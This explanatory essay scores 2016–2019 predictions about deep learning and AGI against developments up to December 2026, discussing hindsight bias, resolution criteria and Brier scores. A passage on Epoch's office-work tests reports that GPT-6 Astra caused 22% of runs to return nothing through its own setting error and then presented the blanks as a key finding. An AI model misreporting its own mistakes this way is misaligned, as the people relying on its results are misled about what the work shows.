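# Scoring the 2016–2019 predictions about deep learning and AGI

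## What was predicted about deep learning in 2016–2019, and what happened

Deep learning is a way of making software by training it instead of writing out its rules. Engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with many layers, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights or parameters. They run examples through it, measure how far its output is from the right answer, shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat this millions of times. In the older tradition, symbolic AI, people write down explicit rules and symbols, and the program reasons with them.

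Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Between 2016 and 2019, AI researchers disagreed, often in public, about whether deep learning would lead to one. A few gave dates and probabilities, but most described their expectations only in prose. Many of those expectations can be checked as of December 2026, although people meant different things by AGI. A 2016 survey of AI researchers, for instance, was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That includes physical work such as plumbing, which many definitions of AGI leave out.

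### The field between 2016 and 2019

By 2016 deep learning was the dominant method in image recognition. In 2012 a deep network won ImageNet, the field's main annual contest, by a wide margin. Within about three years, networks made fewer errors on its test pictures than a person who had practised on them.

The public learned of deep learning through games. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Its neural networks suggested moves and judged positions while a conventional search program worked through the possible continuations, so AlphaGo was not purely a deep learning system. DeepMind trained the networks partly on human games and partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn a reward. Reinforcement learning also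 produced agents for video games. In 2019 one from the San Francisco company OpenAI beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, and one from DeepMind beat professionals at StarCraft II. Each of these agents played only one game, after far more practice than any human player gets, and an observer in 2019 could fairly take them as evidence for either side.

A paper about machine translation turned out to matter more. Until 2017 the standard programs for handling text were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. Each step needs the result of the one before, so processors cannot work on different parts of a sentence at the same time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer, a design without recurrence. In an operation called attention, the network scores the relevance of the other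 words to each word, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of what those words contribute. Attention connects any two words in one step, however long the text is, and lets the computer process all positions at once during training.

The larger model in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) scored 28.4 for English-to-German translation on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. The previous best score was more than two points lower. Training took three and a half days on eight graphics processors, a small fraction of the computation used by the best earlier systems. This reduction probably mattered more than the higher score, because it made much larger networks practical.

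OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a transformer language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI did not train it to answer questions, translate or summarise, but with a suitable prompt it could do all three in a rudimentary way. GPT-2 got 70.7% right on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences where grammar alone does not settle it. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%. GPT-2 also made obvious mistakes, such as writing about fires burning under water, and even on topics that its training data covered heavily, only about half of its samples were reasonable. OpenAI hypothesised that performance would rise further with more data and computing power, which in early 2019 was a guess with some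 evidence behind it.

### Four expectations

One camp expected deep learning to be enough to reach AGI, though its members did not all mean the same thing by "enough". They had seen results improve as networks, data and computing power grew, and they expected the improvement to continue that far.

Critics of deep learning replied that networks trained on examples pick up surface patterns and reason badly about anything unlike those examples. Some wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, an approach called "neurosymbolic", and others expected something else to replace deep learning.

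Several of the people who had built deep learning disagreed with both sides. They expected neural networks to remain in use, but thought the field still lacked one or more basic ideas, such as a way for a machine to learn how the world works by watching it. They doubted that more data and computing power would supply those ideas.

AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced systems under human control, had to choose projects before they knew how deep learning would develop. The value of those projects depended on how it developed, so each choice was a bet on that, even when nobody published a forecast.

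Those bets are why the old disagreement is worth scoring, since a researcher or funder who got the technical question wrong in 2017 could spend years on the wrong systems. If AGI was going to be a large trained network, it made sense to study how such networks respond to training, how to shape them with human judgements, and how to work out what their weights compute. If AGI was going to need machinery that nobody had invented yet, that work might be obsolete before it was needed, and a general mathematical theory of reasoning agents, which assumes little about how they are built, looked like the better use of a career.

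### From GPT-3 to agents

OpenAI tested its own hypothesis within fifteen months. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The design hardly changed from GPT-2. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021, since extended), GPT-3 uses the same kind of transformer with a different pattern of attention.

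The behaviour did change with GPT-3. Given a few worked examples of a new task in the prompt, it could continue in the same manner without any adjustment of its weights, an ability researchers call in-context learning. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) described this ability as mostly absent in GPT-2, and noted that on some tasks, though not all, GPT-3 outperformed models that other groups had trained specifically for those tasks on far more examples. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that the specialists who took part found it remarkable to get such abilities merely from a bigger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

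These systems became known as "large language models", or LLMs, and most people first encountered one in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT was a chat interface to a model from the GPT-3 family that had been trained further, using sample answers written by people and their rankings of the model's own answers. This training made the model follow instructions instead of only continuing a text, as a plain language model does.

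The next big change was again in training. By 2022, researchers had found that a model solves more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives "Let's think step by step" as a sufficient prompt. From 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, companies used reinforcement learning to train models to do this. In outline, the model writes out long working, a program checks the final answer to a mathematics or coding problem, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of working that led to correct answers. The game-playing agents of the 2010s were trained with the same technique, but the network now starts with what it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

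Models that could reason for longer could also act for longer. An agent, in the current sense, is a language model that works through many steps towards a goal, opening files, running programs and clicking through websites. Its harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and checks. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model could fill in online forms, do research on the web, analyse scientific data, and install and test software by itself. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took roughly forty minutes a task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had scored 65.7% and taken about seventy-five minutes a task.

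Games are useful for comparison with 2019 because developers no longer need to build a separate agent for each one. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report on a test with Slay the Spire, a strategy card game that the models play by clicking on the screen. In six months, the leading general-purpose models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at base difficulty. They also did reasonably well at its sequel, which came out this year, so they can have seen much less text about it in training. On the original's hardest setting, the best model won 20% of its runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

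### The state of AI in December 2026

The clearest marker of how far this has gone comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Aaronson (2026) explains it in accessible terms in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Suppose each whole number x had an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the hypothesis is true, the actual number of primes up to n stays very close to the number expected from these chances, with an error not much larger than the square root of n.

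On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, a language model from Anthropic. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than a similar one, and several proof checkers, written by different programmers in different languages, had accepted it.

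*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how much the model contributed. Alpöge had the idea of combining two arguments that already worked in a simplified setting, and steered the work to the right analogue of that setting, but then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". By this account, a person chose the direction and a trained network supplied much of the mathematics. Lean, a program that works entirely by explicit rules, checked the proof, and anyone who wants to use the proof as evidence about deep learning has to decide how to count Lean's role. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas.

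Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon. On Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts, the projected date for a resolution was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026 and about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters do not keep their numbers up to date, so they probably really expected it somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026.

Some people now say that AGI has arrived. When GPT-6 Astra came out, the newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said so. It also reported that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult math problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, called Anthropic's Claude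 Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" is a fair description of abilities that range from the Riemann hypothesis at the high end to some ordinary office work at the low end.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on eleven tasks from its own routine office work, including designing graphics, drafting short research articles and planning experiments. Each model got about as much context as a new hire would, a workspace with a Google account, and one attempt without help. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, where 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that 65% is still a failure, because a manager would send back every one of those pieces of work.

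While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models can do. Clearly defined jobs such as coding and data analysis went better than jobs that call for judgement. Making a basic chart had already been dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 could do it, and Epoch now partly automates that task.

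A second round in November included two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models in that round met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

Agents score lower on freelance work, but their scores there are rising faster. The Remote Labor Index takes real paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation and web development, and human judges compare an agent's product with the professional's. At its launch in October 2025, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, while the newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1% and dates the update to July 2026. By either figure, the rate has grown about sixfold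 in nine months, but a client would still reject more than four in five of the results. Neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra existed in July, so the current rate may well be higher.

A person can do all of this work at a computer. Robotics is further behind, and no robot can yet do the full range of a plumber's or nurse's ordinary work. The machines described in the 2016 survey, which would do every task better and more cheaply than people, therefore do not exist as of December 2026, whether or not one thinks AGI has arrived.

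## Turning an old remark into a claim that can be scored

Few of the people who argued about AGI between 2016 and 2019 wrote their predictions to be scored later. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contains a typical remark: AGI will come someday from some combination of learning algorithms, "likely yet to be invented". If the first AGI turns out to be a very large transformer trained with reinforcement learning, whether the remark was right will depend on whether a better way of training a familiar network counts as a new learning algorithm. The writer then wonders whether scaling up certain existing algorithms would take neural networks further anyway, which makes the remark even harder to score.

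Scoring an old remark takes five steps. The scorer collects statements by a rule chosen in advance, requires a dated text for each, restates the claim in words its author would have accepted at the time, decides what would make it right or wrong, and compares the claim with what rival forecasters were saying. Anyone scoring these remarks in 2026 already knows roughly how things went, and that knowledge can distort every step.

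### Choosing which remarks to score

Two scorings of AI forecasts from autumn 2026 show how much the results depend on which forecasts are chosen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. By early September it had settled five of its eleven predictions, and the only one that had come true was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included a forecast that radiologists would be obsolete and another that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A reader of that page would conclude that people expect too much of AI.

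Seven weeks later, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions by superforecasters (people with an excellent record at predicting world events), AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself with 18 months of progress. Almost all had expected too little progress, and only the company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

Both scorings may well be accurate about the forecasts they cover. But people quote bold predictions more than cautious ones, so a collection of well-known predictions will include many that overshot, whatever forecasters in general believed. Lists of famous quotations from 2016–2019 are worse, because people usually compile them after the outcome is known, to show that somebody was very right or very wrong.

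A sample fixed before the outcome avoids this, because every answer counts whether or not anyone remembers who gave it. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace emailed leading AI scientists a long list of questions about the future of their field, and 352 of them answered. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, jokes that only the experts Grace surveyed saw the AI revolution coming.

Nobody drew a sample like that for the prose predictions. The next best method is to specify the people, the years and the kinds of text, and then include everything those people wrote on the question within those limits, even passages that conflict with the famous one. In 2026 the choice of people can't be entirely free of hindsight, but it can be based on their standing at the time, for instance by including both sides of a public debate or every research agenda that a group of organisations published in those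 years.

### Why a recollection is not enough

Many people now say that they always expected scaling to work or that they never doubted neural networks. Without a document from the time, such a statement should be marked "unsupported". An honest person can misremember this way because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a known outcome was foreseeable or that one foresaw it.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. About 370 students at two Israeli universities read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Each passage came with four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Four other groups were also told that one of the endings was true, each a different one, so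 three of the four were told something false. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the passage.

In one run of the Gurkha story, students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British won gave it 57%. A false ending also raised estimates. Students who read that the Gurkhas won gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among those who read no ending. Across six such experiments with four events, the reported ending seemed likelier in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points in Fischhoff's results.

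The students also disagreed about which facts had mattered. According to the passage, the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In another run, students who had read of a British victory rated this the most relevant fact, at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while students who had read of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.1. Someone who rereads a 2017 essay today also knows what happened next, so if the essay has one sentence about the power of scale and one about missing ideas, the first will now look like the important one.

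Asking people to set the outcome aside barely helped. Fischhoff told 80 more students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and the average rise only shrank to 9.2 points. Another 94 students guessed the answers of students who had not been told the ending. Guessers who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than guessers who did not.

An experiment on memory comes closest to the problem of old AI forecasts. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their answers. If they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had, and if they believed it had not, they remembered giving it a lower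 one.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) closely repeated the experiment in which students had to ignore the ending, with 890 participants, and found a substantial effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025) ran the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, and an effect of only 0.12 when all the comparisons were pooled. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a third attempt, from 2024, which also failed. That attempt's title and main finding are so similar to the Brazilian study's that the two may share data.

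So the exact size of the effect in 1975 is unreliable. But none of those failures tested people's memory of their own predictions, and *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that later studies have found the bias in many experimental and real-world settings. It also says that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might work. A scorer therefore needs procedures, because intending to be fair won't do much to prevent the bias.

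*Hindsight* (Fischhoff, 1974) proposes several safeguards against hindsight bias. One is to go back to the original records. Another is to construct other ways things could have turned out and see how convincing they are. The most thorough is to disguise the case and send it to judges who don't know the outcome, which is impossible here because every competent judge has heard of ChatGPT. However, people who disputed these remarks in 2017 did not know the outcome, and many of their replies are still available. If they took a remark to mean that existing methods would be enough, that is better evidence of its meaning than anyone's reading today.

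Before giving a verdict, the scorer also writes down whether the remark would have been right if deep learning had stalled in 2019. If it would have been right in that case too, it did not predict anything.

### Four meanings of "deep learning is enough"

The restated claim has to keep the author's hedges and idea of AGI, and it has to say what "deep learning" covers, since people define the term very differently. *For the Record* (2023), an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that deep learning will not produce superintelligence and gives a usable rule of thumb. A system counts as deep learning if it has a very large number of parameters, at least in the millions, that start at random values and are arranged in largely uniform layers. The parameters must also be updated by a simple procedure such as backpropagation, the standard method for working out how much each parameter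 contributed to the error. One reader replied that every intelligent system is a special case of deep learning, but under that definition any AGI would count as a success for deep learning.

With a boundary of this sort in place, people who argued about whether deep learning was enough could have had four different expectations:

- Scale alone: the network designs of 2016–2019 would reach AGI if they got more data and computing power.
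- Same paradigm: trained neural networks would reach AGI with new designs and new training methods, but without a new basic principle.
- Hybrid: AGI needs neural networks joined to separate non-neural parts, such as symbolic rules or logic.
- Replacement: something else would supersede deep learning.

Someone who said "deep learning is enough" could have meant scale alone or same paradigm, and someone who denied it could have meant hybrid or replacement. *For the Record* separates the two denials. Its weak thesis, that deep learning will not be sufficient, fits both. Its strong thesis is that the first superintelligence will contain no deep learning, and the author accepts that even a few network layers for processing images would refute it.

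Some forecasters have instead asked whether AGI needs zero, a few or many more breakthroughs as important as deep learning. This doesn't remove the difficulty, because people will disagree about whether reinforcement learning is a breakthrough of that size or a technique within the field.

### Hard cases

Suppose the first AGI is a transformer and nothing else. That fits the same-paradigm reading, but whether it also fits scale alone depends on the date of the remark, because Vaswani and colleagues published the design in 2017. If someone said in 2019 that bigger versions of current networks would lead to AGI, "current networks" included transformers, which it could not have done in 2016. The fair rule is that a remark covers the designs that existed when its author made it. This rule is hard on the optimists of 2016, but without it "current networks" would stretch to include whatever came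 next.

Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, companies have also made large-scale use of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The network is the same, but it learns from its own attempts at problems as well as from existing text. Reinforcement learning was well known in 2016, and AlphaGo used it, so this is still the same paradigm. It falls outside the scale-alone reading unless the author had already included reinforcement learning in the recipe. Companies added the new training because it worked, which doesn't prove that ever larger text predictors would have failed without it, so an AGI built this way would leave the scale-alone reading untested.

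It is sensible to count only the parts that operate when the system is doing its job. This excludes the program that checks the model's answers during this training, which a supporter of the hybrid reading might want to count because it consists of explicit rules. *For the Record* applies the same standard when judging whether a system is free of deep learning. A superintelligence could qualify even if it ran on chips that engineers designed with the help of deep learning.

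A language model that calls a calculator is harder to classify, because the calculator is symbolic software and runs while the model is in use. Two useful criteria are how much the system loses without the symbolic part and which part controls the other. The model controls when the calculator is used and what happens to the result. Without the calculator, the model is slower and less reliable at long sums but can still do most of its work. The combined system is therefore a neural network with a tool. AlphaGo was a hybrid, because its search program controlled the process and called the networks as it ran, and AlphaGo is a much weaker player without search.

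The same questions apply to the harness around an agent. An agent that loses its files and memory in the middle of a long job may well fail, so it does seem to need the harness. But people who said in 2018 that networks needed symbolic reasoning were rarely thinking of file storage. Anyone restating the claim that AGI needs a hybrid system therefore has to specify which non-neural part it needs and what that part is supposed to do.

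That leaves Lean, which checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Part of its role was to convince other people that the proof was correct, and in that role it was no more part of the system than a referee is part of the mathematician. But a proof checker can also report errors while a model is still working, so that the model can correct them, which makes it a working component. Only repeating the work without Lean could show whether the model needed it to reach a correct proof. Even if it did, that would be weak evidence about AGI, because no human mathematician could write 17 million lines of flawless formal proof unaided either. Better evidence for the hybrid reading would be a task that ordinary people can do in their heads but networks cannot do without a symbolic part.

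### Writing the resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the rules that decide whether a prediction came true, and forecasting sites have seen many ways they can go wrong. In June 2020, about ten days after the GPT-3 paper came out, Matthew Barnett posted the main question of this dispute on Metaculus as *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* (2020). It stays open until the end of 2099. In November 2025 the median community forecast was 95%, from 274 people, with a central range of 90% to 99%. An earlier reading, from 267 people, had the same median but a mean of only 85%, so a minority must have been far more doubtful than the median forecaster.

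In ordinary English, "based on deep learning" describes both an AGI that is one large network and one whose network leans heavily on a symbolic reasoner, so a forecaster could answer 95% and still think the advocates of hybrids were right. The wording mainly separates outcomes in which deep learning is replaced from all others, so the 95% doesn't settle the old debate. It is also an opinion about the future, given after GPT-3, so it can't establish what happened or show what people believed in 2017.

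A question meant to test the same-paradigm reading would have to name the principle that must survive. One attempt is the prediction-market question *By the time we reach AGI, will backpropagation be used in its weights optimization?* It counts methods that work in the same spirit as backpropagation, such as those that use an error signal for the whole network. It excludes evolutionary strategies, which in their simplest form make random changes to the weights and keep the ones that help, and methods that use only local error signals. Under the rule of thumb in *For the Record*, a layered network trained by evolution might still count as deep learning, since evolution is also a simple procedure. Neither criterion is wrong, but someone has to choose between them before the outcome is known.

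"AGI" also needs a definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. The LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters gave a median of 2050 under a demanding definition, which requires AGI to outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the cost of a person. The two dates could be consistent if the first refers to something easier.

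There are two common ways to define AGI for scoring. One is a fixed list of tests. Anyone can check the results, but a system may pass without being what people had in mind. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a play-money market on that concern. It stood at 76%, though with only seven traders the figure means little. The other way is to ask people. The backpropagation market requires a broad consensus among technical experts that AGI has arrived, but one prominent dissenter can't block it. *Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council", a panel that would rule on questions too loose for exact criteria. Consensus stays closer to the ordinary meaning of the word, but the experts judge with hindsight. A consensus rule would leave the question open in December 2026, with OpenAI's president saying that AGI is here and others saying "almost".

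Even a careful person can make mistakes when turning a remark into a question. Two people made markets from nearly identical remarks that by 2026 deep learning would seem to have hit a wall at some point in 2023–2025. Manifold's *By EOY 2026, will it seem as if deep learning hit a wall* defines a wall as a great slowdown from the pace of 2021–2023, and its creator will resolve it by judging what most people think. *In 2026, will it be apparent deep learning hit a non-transient wall* compares the best model of 2026 with the best of 2025 on benchmarks, which measures progress in 2026, although the remark was about the years before. Its rule is also reversed, since the market resolves to No, meaning no wall, if there has been no significant progress. Testing the rule on one imaginary outcome with a wall and one without would have caught the reversal, and takes a minute.

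### What can count as evidence before AGI is settled

Old remarks about AGI also differ in logical form, and the form determines what could show them to be wrong.

The safest claim to make was that something was possible. In 2016, for example, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested that AGI might conceivably arrive without fundamentally new ideas. A single AGI of that sort would prove him right, but he can't be proved wrong however long we wait. Because the claim was so safe, its interest depends on whether anyone at the time denied it. If serious people were saying that such an AGI was impossible, then even calling it "conceivable" meant disagreeing with them.

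A claim that AGI must include a certain part denies that AGI is possible without it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made such a claim when he argued that deep learning must be supplemented with other techniques. An AGI without the supplement would refute his claim, but an AGI with it would not prove him right, because a simpler design might also have worked. Until AGI arrives, the most useful evidence comes from testing the reasons people gave. Someone who says that networks need symbols usually names abilities that networks will lack without them, and anyone can test for those abilities now.

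Someone who gave a 30% probability to an event that happened was not wrong, since events with a 30% chance happen quite often. Judging a forecaster requires several forecasts, usually scored with a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes.

Predictions with dates are the easiest to score, though predictions of early AGI are easier than predictions of late AGI. The deadline for "AGI by 2025" has passed. "No AGI before 2040" can fail any day before then, but it can't succeed for another thirteen years. In 2026 the record is therefore bound to contain more settled failures among the early predictions than settled successes among the late ones, and a simple count of hits and misses would be unfair to both groups.

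An event supports a claim that is still open only if it was more likely under that claim than under its main rival. The rise of agents that use ordinary software does little to separate the hybrid reading from the same-paradigm reading, because supporters of both would expect it. Even on the same-paradigm reading, people would naturally give a capable network tools. The rise of these agents would have been much more surprising to someone who thought in 2018 that deep learning was about to be replaced.

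### Rivals and verdicts

The same reasoning applies to credit. By 2019 almost everybody expected neural networks to remain in use for some years, so a person who correctly predicted it deserves very little credit. One simple measure is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability rivals gave it. A forecaster who said 90% when others said 85% has a ratio of about 1.06. One who said 50% when others said 5% has a ratio of 10 and told people far more, despite sounding less sure. The rivals' numbers have to come from the same period as the forecast, which is another reason to leave out the 95% on Metaculus.

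Most prose has no numbers, which makes the comparison rougher. The wording of *For the Record* fits an author who gives the strong thesis a 50% chance as well as one who gives it 95%, so one commenter asked the author for probabilities. The commenter put the thesis at less than 15% and said that 50% would not be far from their own view, while 95% would be a wild claim.

After all this, five verdicts are enough.

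| Verdict | When it applies | An invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Events have met the criteria | "A program will beat the world's best Go players by 2020" |
| Wrong | The deadline has passed, or a counterexample exists | "No neural network will ever write a readable page of prose" |
| Open, with evidence in favour | Only the arrival of AGI can settle the claim, and events so far fit it better than they fit its main rival | "AGI will be a trained neural network" |
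| Open, with evidence against | Only the arrival of AGI can settle the claim, and events so far fit its main rival better | "AGI will contain no neural networks" |
| Unscorable | There is no dated text, or no restatement that both the author and opponents of the time would have accepted | "Something important is still missing" |

This scale deliberately omits "partly right." The *State of AI Report* uses that grade for its own predictions, and by Lee's account five of last year's ten received it, against two hits and three misses. A grade that covers half the cases doesn't tell a reader much. If someone said in 2018 that networks would soon write fluent text and would never do mathematics, it is more informative to mark the first half right and the second half wrong. The report does have a good rule for predictions with several conditions, which is to grade them on all the conditions and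 not only the easiest.

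## Scoring forecasts that came with dates and probabilities

The 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) is the largest set of numerical forecasts from the period, and many of its dates have now passed. In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The invitation didn't mention the subject, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on it. The 21% who answered were somewhat newer to the field than those who didn't (8.6 years against 11.1) and had fewer citations, but they came from much the same countries.

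The scorable part of AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) is a list of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, winning at poker and writing a bestselling novel. Each participant received a random subset of the questions, so between 24 and 52 people answered about each milestone. They had to say when the task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

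Grace and colleagues asked for these forecasts in two ways. They requested either the years by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, or the probability that it would be feasible within ten years and within some longer periods. The two methods should give matching answers, but often they didn't. Levermore (2023), who later scored the survey, gives the example of a song good enough for the US Top 40. People put the 50% chance ten years away when asked for a year, but gave a probability of 27.5% when asked for the chance within ten years.

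The forecasts for human-level AI were far less consistent. Most participants estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and their combined forecast gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, by 2061. A smaller group estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast gave that a 50% chance within 122 years, by 2138. But a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, so the second date should not be later than the first, and it was 77 years later. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74.

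Neither date can be scored yet. The forecast also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, by 2025. It did not arrive, but at such a low probability the panel's penalty under the scoring rule is almost zero.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25, whatever happens. The 10% chance of HLMI by 2025 scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01.

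Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If an event has probability q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so the forecaster can't reduce it. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging.

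Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events, about ten of them happen. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Someone who knew only that a third of the events on a list would happen could give each one a 33% chance and be perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts wouldn't show which events were more likely than others.

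### Levermore's scoring in 2023

Levermore, then at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked the milestones in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. A task counted as feasible if a lab could finish it within a year, so he compared what labs had publicly achieved by then with the forecasts for five and a half years. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been met, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The experts had expected about nine, and their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21.

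He also tested whether different dates would have scored better. If every forecast had been 1.5 times further away, the score would have been about 0.27, and if 1.5 times closer, 0.29. Shifts by a factor of 1.2 gave 0.25 and 0.24, respectively. The panel as a whole therefore predicted progress neither too fast nor too slow, at least up to that point.

Some copies of the post still give the original score of 0.19, including the copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* on the AI Impacts blog. Two days after publication, Levermore changed two verdicts in response to readers' comments. StarCraft went from met to unmet because DeepMind's program had not reliably beaten the very best players. Explaining a computer's moves in a game went from unmet to met because ChatGPT could do it. The count stayed at ten, and the score rose to the current figure of 0.21.

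His table has enough detail to reproduce both numbers. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the experts had given, with 10% as the minimum. This leaves 24 milestones at 10%, seven at 50% and one, poker, at 90%. Six of the 24 had happened and scored 0.81 each, while the other 18 scored 0.01 each. The seven at 50% scored 0.25 each, and poker scored 0.01. The total is 6.8, and dividing by 32 gives 0.21. StarCraft was at 50%, so changing its verdict made no difference, and the whole correction came from the milestone about explaining game moves.

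A score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.22 a forecaster would have scored by expecting nine of the 32 milestones to happen, having no idea which, and giving each a 28% chance. The experts did know something about which tasks would come first. When Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the milestones, the score was 0.31, though he did this only once and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. His rounding also counts against the experts, as he says, because a forecast that had climbed to 40% by the cut-off was still entered as 10%.

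### Alexander's grading and the repeat surveys

Alexander graded the same list in June 2023 and was at first very impressed. By his count, the experts had expected six milestones too early and six too late, and had been badly wrong only about the video game Angry Birds.

Alexander's main table has eleven milestones met, against Levermore's ten. They disagreed about a history essay good enough for high marks at high school. In February, Levermore had found only middling marks for ChatGPT's essays. Alexander wrote after the release of GPT-4 in March and counted the essay as met in 2023, the year the experts had named. Adding this hit to Levermore's calculation would have made the experts' score worse, about 0.24 instead of 0.21, because his rounding turned "an even chance by 2023" into 10%. Whether the forecast was exactly right depends on which of two versions of the question one uses. Grace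 and colleagues averaged the two and reported 2026.

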